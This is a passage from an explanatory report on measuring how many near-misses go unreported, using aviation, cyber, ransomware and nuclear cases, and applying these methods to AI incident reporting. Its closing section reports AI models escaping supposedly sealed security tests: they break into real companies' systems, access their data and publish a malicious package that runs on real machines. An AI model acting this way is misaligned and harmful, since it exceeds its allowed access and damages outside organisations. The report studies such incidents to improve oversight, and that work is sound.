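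Reviewers disagreed about how much of the survey was usable. GAO called NAOMS a successful proof of concept whose flaws a new survey could fix. The National Research Council advised against using the public data for either rates or trends, but it had access only to the edited version, which grouped answers into whole years and left no way to correct the biases. Robert Dodd and Krosnick, who had both worked on the survey, maintained that the data were good enough to analyse. Nobody completed a full analysis of the original answers, so the best-funded survey of its kind produced no defensible estimate of the share of events missing from official counts, except a very rough one for bird strikes.

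### Asking firms about cyber breaches

A survey can avoid mismatched definitions by asking the same respondents about both incidents and reports. The UK government's annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey asks a random sample of businesses whether they identified a breach or attack in the past 12 months, and whether they told anyone outside the organisation about the most disruptive one. Firms that told nobody have usually said the breach wasn't significant enough.

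If, to use invented numbers, 40 of 100 firms had a breach and 10 of those 40 told an outsider, there are three undisclosed cases for each disclosed one. The analyst doesn't need an official register or have to check whether two databases define a breach in the same way.

That ratio would understate what the public doesn't know, for three reasons. The question asks about a firm's worst breach, which the firm is more likely to tell somebody about than its other breaches. "Anyone outside" can mean a bank or an IT supplier, neither of which publishes anything. And firms can only describe breaches they found. If they miss 20% of breaches, as Laube and Böhme assumed, the 40 known cases become 50 and the ratio rises from 3 to 4. But the UK survey also counts attacks that didn't lead to a breach, and phishing emails make up much of the total. A high ratio for "breaches and attacks" is therefore less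 worrying than it sounds, because few people would want a public record of every phishing email.

### What pilots say about staying silent

Surveys that count events reveal little about why people didn't report them. According to a summary in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026), Kioulepoglou and colleagues interviewed pilots working in Greece and found that fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers discouraged them from reporting incidents. The economic models leave out these personal consequences of reporting. Immunity from official penalties would remove only some of them, because a pilot who is safe from a fine can still worry about what colleagues will think. Interviews in one country can't show how common such fears are elsewhere, and Kolomiiets expects them to vary between operators.

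Willingness to report also changes over time. Gao and colleagues compared accidents with voluntary reports in US commercial aviation and found that accidents "Granger-cause" reports, meaning that past accidents and past reports together predict future reports better than past reports alone. This doesn't prove that the accidents caused the reports, but a case in the US Government Accountability Office's audit fits that reading. In 2006 an airliner in Kentucky crashed while trying to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short. Reports of pilots using the wrong runway then jumped. Pilots had presumably not started making the mistake more often. They may have become more willing to admit it, or they may have begun to see an old slip as a near-miss, and the count doesn't show which.

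The ratio of unreported to reported events in any one year is a poor guide to later years, because the share of events that people report can change. Suppose 100 wrong-runway events happen every year, and pilots report 10 of them in the year before an accident and 20 in the year after. The ratio drops from 9 to 4 even though the runways are as dangerous as before. Someone who looked only at the reports would conclude that the problem had doubled.

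### What a survey of AI developers would have to ask

Nobody appears to have published a confidential survey of AI developers' staff that counts near-misses. Such a survey would be fairly cheap compared with NAOMS, because it would cover a small number of people at a few companies. It could also measure several steps of the reporting chain at once, including how many of the events that staff noticed were logged internally, reported to an authority or published.

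The questions should describe events and avoid the word "near-miss". Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that many people remember a near-miss as a success, so an engineer who would answer "none" to a question about near-misses might still recall several concrete cases. A usable set might be:

- In the past 60 days, how many agent runs did you supervise or review?
- In how many of them did an agent attempt an action that it had no permission to take?
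- What stopped it: a permission check, a monitor, a person or nothing?
- Did it happen in a test, in internal use or in a customer's system?
- How many colleagues also know about it first-hand?
- Did you report it, to whom, and if not, why not?

The first question provides the denominator. The question about colleagues corrects for double counting, which would be worse than in aviation because staff discuss striking events with each other. If four people saw the same event, each report counts as a quarter of an event, so the estimated total is correct however many of the four the researchers interview. GAO describes the same correction for pilots, but Battelle could not apply it reliably because its questionnaire didn't link events to aircraft.

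Respondents should also check their logs as they answer. The council criticised NAOMS for not making pilots consult their logbooks, and AI engineers have much better records in their stored transcripts. Checking even one answer in ten against those transcripts would show how far errors of memory inflate or deflate the other answers.

Sample size limits what such a survey could measure. Interviewing 500 engineers, each about a 60-day period, covers about 82 years of work in total. An event that each engineer encounters once a year would turn up about 82 times, with a chance error of roughly 11%. One that each encounters once in 50 years would turn up once or twice, and a single false answer could double the count. A survey of this size therefore suits everyday failures such as blocked commands, but would be close to useless for measuring how often models break into outside companies' systems.

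Confidentiality would be harder to guarantee for AI developers' staff than it was for pilots. There are only a few large developers, so readers could guess which company a result came from, and a specific description could identify the team. Some statistical agencies suppress any figure based on fewer than five answers, but doing so here would remove much of the detail. Employment contracts may also forbid staff to discuss such events with outsiders, so the developers would probably have to give permission. Needing their permission would give them influence over publication, and NASA's experience suggests agreeing on the terms of release before the first interview.

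## Automatic records compared with what people report

Surveys depend on what people remember, but an automatic system logs every event that meets a fixed definition, whether or not anybody noticed it. Checking which logged events also appear in human reports is the most direct way to measure the capture rate, which is the share of events that people report. If a radar system logs 100 close passes between aircraft and pilots report 12 of them, the capture rate is 12%, or about seven unreported events for each reported one.

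Investigators have to match reports to logged events one by one. Suppose the pilots in this example filed 30 reports, but 18 of them described passes too distant for the log to include. Comparing only the totals would give a capture rate of 30%, more than twice the true rate. But investigators often have only the totals, because confidential reports carry no names or flight numbers.

Collecting more human reports doesn't solve under-reporting. Kolomiiets combined 279,485 aviation occurrences from 128 sources and warns that under-reporting in those sources carries over to the combined collection.

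### Close encounters near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, wanted to know how often aircraft had come close to colliding there before. Analysts went back through radar data covering 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives three counts of encounters between commercial airplanes and helicopters:

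- 15,214 in which the aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically;
- 210 in which they were less than 600 feet apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically;
- 85 in which they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

Michigan Public (2025) reported the first and last of these counts six weeks after the collision. Both counts came from radar data going back more than three years.

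The widest definition gives about 4,700 encounters a year, but people filed only roughly 30 reports a year. Pilots filed 85 confidential reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, or about 18 a year. (The radar data also contain 85 very close encounters, but this is a coincidence, and nobody has matched the two sets.) Controllers filed about eight mandatory reports and two confidential ones a year. NASA's voluntary system and the FAA's database of near mid-air collisions each received about one a year. These averages cover different periods, but even if every report described a different event, the reports could have covered only about one in 150 of the 4,700 encounters.

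Most of those encounters probably didn't need a report. Helicopter pilots near the airport often agreed to keep clear of an airliner by sight, and the radar data don't show when they had done so. A stricter definition leaves out more of this ordinary traffic. The 18 pilot reports a year equal 0.4% of the first count, 28% of the second and 68% of the third. The percentages rise because the number of logged events falls while the number of reports stays the same, so they don't show that pilots reported a larger share of the more dangerous encounters. They would rise in the same way if pilots had reported only the mildest ones. With all 30 reports, the last figure would be about 115%, and a capture rate can't exceed 100%.

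An Army search of its records found 24 near-miss reports from October 2019 to February 2025. None came from near the airport, although military flights made up 79% of the helicopter traffic on nearby routes in the 13 months before the collision. Some helicopter crews may never have known about an encounter, because a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system gets no warning when an airliner's system tells its pilots to climb or descend.

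### Who had the data, and why nobody acted

The FAA's air traffic branch had access to the radar data and to reports from controllers, but it had not used the radar data to track how close helicopters and airliners came to each other, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony to Congress by the NTSB's chair. PSA, which operated the airliner in the collision, could not see those measurements, and the industry-wide data it did receive arrived three to six months late. The Army did not take part in the data-sharing programme.

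The FAA also had software that flagged risky encounters automatically. It sent reviewers 874 alerts for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. Homendy explains that the reviewers mainly checked for rule violations and did not normally search the voluntary reports. These events passed the detection step of the reporting chain but not the recognition step.

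Automatic collision-avoidance records near Reagan airport were least complete at the low altitudes where the two aircraft collided. Below about 900 feet, the systems suppress instructions to climb or descend, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. The systems still issue milder warnings at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them. Despite these gaps, a comparison with other airports would have been reassuring. Between February 2020 and February 2025, the systems told pilots near Reagan to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257.

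Tower controllers had identified the danger without the radar count. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA did not adopt the proposal. It also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to movements on the ground. So better reporting alone probably would not have prevented the accident.

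### Controllers' errors before and after automatic detection

The FAA called an air traffic controller's failure to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart an operational error. Its high-altitude control centres had long used software to detect these errors, but nearly 300 towers and approach facilities relied on controllers to report their own. Flight Safety Foundation (2003) reported an audit's conclusion that the FAA was making progress because reported errors had fallen 11%, to 1,061, in fiscal year 2002. With so much self-reporting, the fall could equally have meant that controllers were reporting fewer of the errors they made.

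Managers could also hide errors. At the approach facility for Dallas/Fort Worth, auditors found that managers had failed to investigate errors for seven years, and later found that they had labelled errors as pilots' mistakes or as "non-events". Quality Digest reported that the FAA removed the facility's manager and assistant manager and brought forward the installation of software there to detect losses of separation. A later, wider review by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009), found that the FAA's procedures did not ensure accurate reporting across facilities.

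The FAA then extended automatic detection and introduced confidential reporting for controllers. Reported errors rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. The agency attributed most of the rise to better reporting. If so, many errors had previously gone unrecorded.

*FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) tested this explanation against data from the high-altitude centres, which had used automatic detection for years. Reported errors there rose by 39%, from 353 to 489. The auditors concluded that part of the overall rise was real.

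The same figures allow a rougher calculation. Reported errors at all the other facilities rose from 881 to 1,398, but the later figure includes 147 landings in southern California that counted as errors only because the FAA's safety oversight office withdrew a waiver. Without them, the count is 1,251. If real errors at these facilities had risen by the same 39% as at the centres, the count would have reached about 1,220 with no improvement in reporting. Better reporting would then explain only about 30 of the 653 additional errors.

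That estimate is probably too low. Confidential reporting, better replay tools and stricter checks on radio phrasing could have raised the count at the centres too, and the centres handle different traffic. But without a comparison group, a jump in reports after a new detection system arrives is weak evidence of how many events used to be hidden.

The FAA estimated that reviewing all the data from its detection software would add 600 to 900 possible losses of separation a day, when the official count of errors was about five a day. If one in 100 of these was an uncounted controller error, there would be between one and two uncounted errors for each official one. If one in ten was, there would be 12 to 17. Nobody knew which rate was closer to the truth, because the FAA investigated only cases in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. It had 16 investigators at the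 time, so a full review would have given each of them about 40 to 55 extra cases a day.

The auditors also checked events that controllers had reported in confidence against the FAA's official database and found that about half were missing, though some of the reports described potential losses of separation or other hazards. The FAA replied that its software caught the vast majority of losses of separation. The auditors knew of no attempt to match the software's alerts with the confidential reports, and some facilities, including Honolulu, had equipment that didn't work with the software.

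### Ransomware and bird strikes

A criminal group's files can also serve as the second record. In July 2022 the FBI gained access to the servers of Hive, a gang that encrypted organisations' data and demanded payment to restore it. There it could see whom Hive had attacked, whether or not the victims had told anyone. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement.

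Ransomware attackers have to ask for money, so almost every victim must have known about the attack. The 20% therefore measures willingness to report, with little effect from failures to detect attacks. But Wray gave a rounded share without the counts behind it, and some of the other victims may have told an insurer or a regulator.

Wildlife strikes are a useful contrast because they embarrass nobody. The biologist Richard Dolbeer compared strikes in airports' own logs with those in the FAA's national database. The logs don't depend on pilots filing reports, but they aren't automatic either, since somebody has to find the dead bird or notice the damage. Any strikes missing from both records would make the share captured by the national database look too high.

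A single capture rate for bird strikes would be misleading, because Wei and Heim cite 91% for commercial aircraft, while the rate for civil aircraft of all kinds may be 20%.

### Whether severe events are reported more often

The table brings these results together. The Reagan percentages divide yearly reports by yearly encounters, so they aren't true capture rates.

| Events | Checked against | Severity | Share in human reports or official records |
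| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet, Reagan airport | Radar | Mostly low | Under 1% |
| The same, within 600 feet and 400 feet | Radar | Higher | Pilot reports equal 28% of the count; true rate unknown |
| The same, within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | Radar | Higher | Pilot reports equal 68% of the count; true rate unknown |
| Air traffic safety events | Controllers' confidential reports | Mixed | About 50% |
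| Wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft | Other strike records | Mostly low | About 91% |
| Wildlife strikes on all civil aircraft | Other estimates | Mostly low | Possibly as low as 20% |
| Hive ransomware attacks | The gang's servers | High | About 20% |

Across different kinds of event, severity is a poor guide to the capture rate. Bird strikes, which mostly do no harm, have the highest rate in the table, and ransomware attacks, which can shut down a hospital, have one of the lowest. A pilot loses almost nothing by reporting a bird strike. People have more to lose by admitting to a severe event, and ransomware gangs add to the incentive for silence by offering to keep the attack quiet if the victim pays.

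Among events of the same kind, severity might still affect which ones people report. The FAA graded controllers' errors by how much of the required distance between aircraft remained, with category A the most serious. Between fiscal 2009 and 2010, category A errors rose by 16%, from 37 to 43. The rate of category A and B errors combined rose by 36%, and errors of all kinds rose by 53%. This pattern is consistent with facilities having already reported most of the serious errors, and the new systems adding mainly mild ones.

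But a rise from 37 to 43 could easily be chance, and the pattern reversed the following year, when Category A errors rose to 55 while the total barely moved, from 1,887 to 1,895. That total depended on the FAA's decision to reclassify 157 events at Charlotte's airport as non-events. Counting them would have made the total about 9% higher than the year before. These figures give only weak support to the idea that controllers report serious errors more reliably.

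A proper test would match reports to logged events one by one and compare the share of events that were reported at each level of severity. At Reagan airport, this would mean counting how many of the 85 very close encounters appear in a pilot's or controller's report, then doing the same for a random sample of the other 15,000.

### What a threshold leaves out

An automatic log contains only the events its designers set it to record. In *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions*, Wallace, Winter and colleagues (2023) used a sensor at Dallas-Fort Worth airport to track drones for 35 months. They compared 459,549 drone flights with the tracks of nearby aircraft and found 24 encounters closer than 500 feet.

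The FAA's database lists 137 reported drone sightings around Dallas and Fort Worth for 2019 and 2020, while sensor data for the same years yielded 15 close encounters. Many of the sightings were probably of drones at a safe distance, since pilots report drones that merely worry them and have trouble judging their distance. Some sightings turn out not to be of drones.

The sensor also missed events because it could detect only drones made by DJI, whose estimated market share ranges from 54% to 80%. If other drones had close encounters at the same rate, the true number would be between 30 and 44. The definition of a close encounter affects the count at least as much. Some researchers require aircraft to be within 100 feet vertically as well as 500 feet horizontally, and at least half of the 24 encounters would fail that test, because the median vertical distance was 305 feet.

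Even with a perfect log, someone has to decide what counts as one event. Wallace and colleagues found that one drone near a runway approach came close to eight airliners in 84 minutes, accounting for a third of all the encounters they found. Counting eight near-misses reflects the danger to passengers, but a regulator deciding whom to stop would count one reckless flight.

Logs also fill up with harmless events if the threshold is low. A study that Homendy cites examined 607 conflict alerts, which warn controllers when aircraft may be getting too close, and estimated that 81–87% were nuisance alerts. In the busy airspace around airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of alerts, often because the conflict had already resolved. Controllers at Reagan airport told investigators that they heard such alerts often.

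Suppose 13 to 19 of 100 alerts are genuine, and controllers file reports on five of those. The capture rate is 5% of all alerts but 26% to 38% of genuine ones. Counting every alert would therefore give 19 unreported events for each reported one, instead of about two or three. Anyone using stored AI transcripts as an automatic log would need to make the same correction, by having people check a random sample of flagged events to estimate how many are genuine before calculating the capture rate.

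Analysts also need to define what counts as a near-miss before they count them. The NTSB found that the lack of a standard measure of "too close" made it hard to compare airports or track one airport over time. It recommended that the FAA write an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of every event that meets it.

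## What compelled reviews of nuclear records uncovered

US nuclear regulators already have the kind of objective definition that the NTSB wants for close encounters between aircraft. They calculate how likely each reported event was to damage the reactor core, and count it as a near-miss if the probability passes a fixed threshold. But the method relies on honest reports. In Japan, two government-ordered searches of old records found that utilities had falsified or withheld many reports.

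### Near-misses by calculation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that takes a plant part of the way towards core damage.

Analysts start with the event reports that plants have to file and set aside those that clearly matter little. They run each of the others through a risk model of the plant, which contains the combinations of failures that would damage the core. If the plant had a disruption, such as a loss of grid power, they calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given which equipment was working. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls this the conditional core damage probability. If equipment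 was broken but not needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An increase of one in a million or more makes the fault a precursor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant's yearly chance of core damage is 1 in 100,000, and that it rises to 5 in 100,000 when a backup generator is broken. A generator that stays broken for three months adds a quarter of the difference, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the threshold, even if the grid never failed during those months.

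In *Final ASP Analysis*, the NRC analyst Christopher Hunter (2025) examined a real fault of this kind at the South Texas Project. On 5 October 2024, a pressure-relief valve in the cooling system of the plant's first reactor failed to open from the control room. The reactor was producing no power, but the valve might have been out of action for up to a year. Hunter estimated that the fault raised the probability of core damage by three in a million, so it counted as a precursor.

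A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 did not count, although its calculated risk was twice as high. The fire shut down the reactor and left some safety equipment running on a diesel generator, and analysts put the chance of core damage at six in a million. For events that actually happen at a plant, the NRC's threshold varies by plant, and Waterford's was 18 in a million.

Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24, of which 16 fell below the precursor threshold. The remaining eight reports yielded nine precursors because one described a fault that affected two reactors. The numbers were similar in 2023, when analysts screened out 119 of 138 reports and studied the other 19 (Hunter, 2024, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report*).

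The 2024 total also included a tenth precursor, a diesel generator failure at Waterford. The plant had issued no event report for it, and inspectors supplied the evidence instead. Ten precursors are too few to estimate what share event reports capture, but this case shows why the NRC doesn't rely on operators' reports alone.

The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the total calculated risk. A record that missed only those two would include 97% of the precursors but account for only about a third of the risk.

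AI developers have no accepted model of how a blocked command or an escaped test might lead to a disaster, so nobody can do this calculation for AI near-misses. As a substitute, Alejandro Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests that developers write down their argument that a model does not threaten national security before releasing it. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it hurt no one. This would cover many near-misses, but each developer would be judging its own events against a standard it had written.

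### The cracks Tokyo Electric left out

The NRC's method fails if the operator's records are false. In 2000 a former inspector for General Electric, which checked reactors for Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), told the Japanese government that TEPCO had mishandled cracks found in 1989.

The ministry telephoned TEPCO on 4 July 2000 to ask it to check the story, and TEPCO replied in writing the next day. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* then lists almost two years of letters and follow-up questions. The regulator did not suggest asking General Electric for information until June 2001, and General Electric answered that the man in charge of the work had left the company. The case progressed only after the two companies' lawyers began a joint investigation in March 2002. In May, General Electric told TEPCO that there might be 24 more cases.

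The regulator published a list of 29 suspected cases on 29 August 2002, almost 26 months after the first telephone call. Until then, only TEPCO executives and regulators had known about the matter, according to NS Energy. The regulator had also revealed the whistleblower's identity, as The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reported. This could have discouraged others from coming forward.

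TEPCO eventually concluded that its staff had acted improperly in 16 of the 29 cases, which it describes individually in *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)*. Nine of the 16 concerned cracks, or signs of cracks, in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. In six of those nine, the English version of the inspection report mentioned the cracks but the Japanese version did not. TEPCO therefore had the evidence in its own files, and anyone who compared the two versions could have found it.

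The ministry had already come close to discovering the concealment in 1998, when it sent inspectors to the second reactor at Fukushima Daiichi after an anonymous tip about cracks. TEPCO asked for the cracks to be deleted from the English report too, so that both versions would match. Staff also positioned a metal plate to hide the cracks on the old shroud from the inspectors. At the first reactor, somebody had painted repair clamps black to make them harder to spot.

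The inspectors had a specific tip about one reactor, but the concealment lasted another four years. Real audits can be much less effective than the perfect audits in Laube and Böhme's model.

TEPCO said its maintenance staff cared most about finishing inspections and restarting their reactors on time, and felt bound to follow precedent even when they thought it was wrong, according to Modern Power Systems. Japan's parliament responded with tougher penalties for withholding information. It also changed the law so that an operator could keep running a reactor with known damage, after estimating how fast the damage would grow. This second change may have mattered more, because engineers have a strong reason not to record a crack if they expect any crack to keep the reactor shut.

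Not all of the 29 suspicions were sound. The regulator's preliminary findings, which The Japan Times also reported, divided them as follows.

| Regulator's preliminary finding | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Possible failure to meet technical requirements | 6 |
| Neglect, or falsified inspection results | 5 |
| Poor attitude to safety | 4 |
| No problem | 14 |

The regulator found fault in 15 cases and TEPCO in 16, so quoting the original 29 as the number of falsifications nearly doubles it. The 14 cleared cases came from differences of technical opinion between TEPCO and General Electric. Other lists of allegations may also include such disagreements.

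The regulator told all nuclear operators to inspect their own records, and by late September cases had emerged at utilities other than TEPCO. Staff there had hidden cracks in cooling pipes, and in some cases repaired the pipes without reporting why, according to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*.

### A second search finds what the first missed

TEPCO completed its review of inspection records in February 2003. Four years later, a second, broader search uncovered far more serious events, some decades old.

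The second search followed the discovery in October 2006 that Chugoku Electric had falsified data at a hydroelectric plant. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Not Again* describes this case and the similar discoveries that followed at other companies, including false seawater temperatures at nuclear plants. On 30 November the regulator ordered the utilities to search the records of all their power stations for falsified data and missing paperwork, and to report by the end of March 2007.

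On 15 March 2007, Hokuriku Electric announced that it had concealed an unplanned criticality that occurred at its Shika plant in June 1999, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *On Ensuring Transparency and the Public's Confidence in the Safety Assurance* (2007). A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. This is normal while a reactor is running, but the Shika reactor was shut down for its periodic inspection.

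A week later TEPCO disclosed that a similar event had occurred 28 years earlier, on 2 November 1978, at the third reactor of Fukushima Daiichi. It had lasted seven and a half hours, and the operators had not realised what was happening for the first five, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007), from the press service of the Communist Party's newspaper. If TEPCO had published the event at the time, Hokuriku's staff might have learned from it in the two decades before they had their own.

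In the same week, utilities announced that control rods, which slow the chain reaction, had slipped out of place at five more reactors without causing criticality. The companies said they had not reported these events because the rules did not require it when there was no emergency shutdown, according to Japan Press Weekly's *At 4 other N-plants, control rods fell off* (2007). If the companies were right about the rules, they broke no law by staying silent, but other operators still missed the warning.

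TEPCO's first review concentrated on records of voluntary inspections, while the second also covered inspections required by law and began by asking people what they remembered. TEPCO held group discussions with 1,874 engineers and interviewed 60 experienced inspectors, some of them retired, according to its summary of nuclear findings, *原子力発電設備に係る点検結果の概要*. Investigators then looked up the documents on whatever people recalled. Kansai Electric spent about 2,300 person-days on records and interviewed about 5,000 staff, according to its report on the search, *発電設備に係る点検結果報告書* (2007).

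Interviews matter in such a search because a well-falsified record looks like an ordinary one, so a reader has no reason to question a number unless somebody remembers that it was invented. This reliance on memory limits how far back the search can go. TEPCO could reach a 1978 event, but a search at a plant whose staff had all died or moved away would miss any falsification that only they knew about.

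As time passed, companies also had less to lose by reporting old misconduct, which lowered *D* in the earlier inequality. TEPCO admitted falsifying technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002, all past the three-year limit for prosecution, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at n-plants*. The government's order probably raised *q*, the chance of exposure, because every company knew that its rivals and their contractors were searching too.

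The regulator's conclusion that its new inspection system was working is therefore hard to accept at face value. It rested on utilities having reported no unlawful falsification after October 2003, when the system began, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Toward Recovery of the Public's Confidence in Efforts to Assure the Safety* (2007). Falsification may have stopped, but recent offences were the ones for which people could still lose their jobs or face prosecution, so the utilities would probably have reported much the same if it had continued on a smaller scale.

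The Government of Japan's *原子力の安全に関する条約 日本国第４回国別報告書* (2007), its national report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, describes utilities' promises to preserve alarm system printouts and give inspectors free access, among other remedies. Investigators can later compare the printouts with what staff wrote down, but this check is unreliable if someone has edited both.

### Ninety-eight cases or ten thousand

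Published totals for the second search differ by a factor of more than thirty. The government's national report lists 316 cases across all types of power plant, including 98 at nuclear plants. *Nuclear State and Industry*, an article in the anti-nuclear group newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo, lists 10,646 irregularities, including 455 at nuclear plants. TEPCO accounted for 230 of the 455 and Chubu Electric for 123. Press reports at the end of March counted 97 nuclear cases. World Nuclear News' *Japan orders stricter checks at reactors* attributed all 316 cases to nuclear plants, probably by mistake.

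| | Nuclear plants | All power plants | Nuclear share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government of Japan | 98 | 316 | 31% |
| Nuke Info Tokyo | 455 | 10,646 | 4% |

Most of the gap probably comes from whether a repeated practice counts once or every time. For example, Kansai Electric's *発電設備の点検結果*, a one-page table of results, lists 25 improper events at its hydroelectric plants, which came from two distinct cases. Including breaches of Japan's river law raises the number of cases from two to four and the number of events from 25 to 959. The number of events rises nearly fortyfold mostly because the company had done the same thing in many places.

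Most of what the utilities found was arguably minor. Kansai Electric graded its eight nuclear events by seriousness, and none fell into the top grade, which required both a breach of the rules and unsound equipment. One broke a law, the plant's safety rules or an agreement with local authorities. Three had only a slight bearing on any of these, and four broke only the company's internal rules. Kansai was grading itself, but TEPCO's disclosures were similarly mixed. They included an emergency shutdown in 1992 and a failed backup generator in 1995 that staff had never recorded, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco admits further data falsification* (2007). They also included five occasions when a reactor exceeded its permitted output by 0.1%.

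A rough comparison with the United States supports this view. About 5% of US event reports in 2024 described a precursor. If Japan's 98 nuclear cases had been a random sample of similar events, around five would have been precursors and the rest would have mattered little for the risk of core damage.

The 98 cases were not a random sample, however. Staff are more likely to falsify a record when the truth would delay a restart or alarm the public, and the 98 included two criticality events that any regulator would have wanted to know about at once. The defenders are right about the typical case, but in the US data two of the 74 events carried most of the risk, so the seriousness of the typical case is a poor guide to what regulators lost by not knowing about the worst ones.

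The Japanese reviews also can't provide a ratio of hidden to public cases. They counted hidden cases from about three decades, grouping cracked equipment with missing paperwork, and many of those cases would not have had to be reported. Calculating a ratio would require comparing how many events of one kind, such as unplanned shutdowns, were concealed and how many were properly reported over the same years.

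### Rust at Davis-Besse

Evidence of a near-miss can also be in a plant's files for years without anyone understanding it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water.

Photographs from a refuelling shutdown in 2000 had shown rust-red deposits on the lid, and fine rust had been clogging filters inside the reactor building. Staff cleaned up the deposits and changed the filters, treating these as separate maintenance problems, when together they showed that a steel part was dissolving.

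The NRC rated the combined faults at Davis-Besse a "significant precursor", which means a calculated risk of core damage of at least one in a thousand. That minimum is a thousand times the usual threshold for a fault. An NRC summary covering a later decade still listed Davis-Besse as the most recent significant precursor.

A search for falsified records might not have found this problem, because the photographs were genuine. A stricter duty to report would not have helped either while the staff saw nothing to report. Concealment played some part, since the operator later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about how well they had inspected the lid. But before that, the staff had failed to recognize the problem, as with the FAA's 874 alerts near Reagan airport. To find it, a reviewer would have needed to know what rust on those filters implied.

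### Lists of weapon accidents and nuclear events

The Pentagon's public list of nuclear weapons accidents, which has 32 entries for 1950 to 1980, looks far too short. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser described an internal study for Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, which found that at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968.

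The larger number is about 37 times the smaller, but this is not the ratio of hidden events to public ones. The Pentagon counted accidents, while Sandia counted weapons, and a single event could involve several weapons. Sandia also included "incidents", a milder category than accidents. Its engineers wanted to know what falls, fires and electrical faults a weapon might have to survive, so they had a reason to include events that put no member of the public in danger. The two counts also cover different periods. Differences in definition could therefore explain most of the gap, but nobody can say how much remains without matching the two lists event by event.

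Researchers who compile their own lists of civil nuclear events have found gaps in earlier lists. For *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette built a dataset about twice the size of the best earlier one. They also criticised the International Atomic Energy Agency for not publishing a historical database of its severity ratings. If the earlier dataset was a subset of theirs, it contained at most about half of the events that outsiders could find. A group at ETH Zurich, where Sornette works, later extended this approach to about 1,250 safety-significant events.

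These databases can recover published events that others overlooked, but not events that an operator concealed. Even a thorough list compiled in 2006 would have omitted Shika. The databases also over-represent failures in countries whose regulators publish every event report, so a country with few entries may have safe reactors or may just publish few reports.

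## What AI developers and testers found in their own logs

AI developers can search old records much more easily than the Japanese utilities could. Software saves a transcript while the model works, so the record doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and other software can read millions of transcripts. After a serious break-in in July 2026, at least two developers reviewed their old transcripts.

### Anthropic's three searches

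On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It looked for signs that Claude had done so from an environment that should have been sealed. By the next day it had found the three incidents.

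In all six runs behind those incidents, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had supplied the test environments, whose internet connection had gone unnoticed. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional one and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped once it identified the target as real.

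Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a spot check would probably have missed some or all of them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts before then. A random tenth of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and about a 0.3% chance of including runs from all three incidents.

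The July search was incomplete. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and before METR saw the transcripts. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

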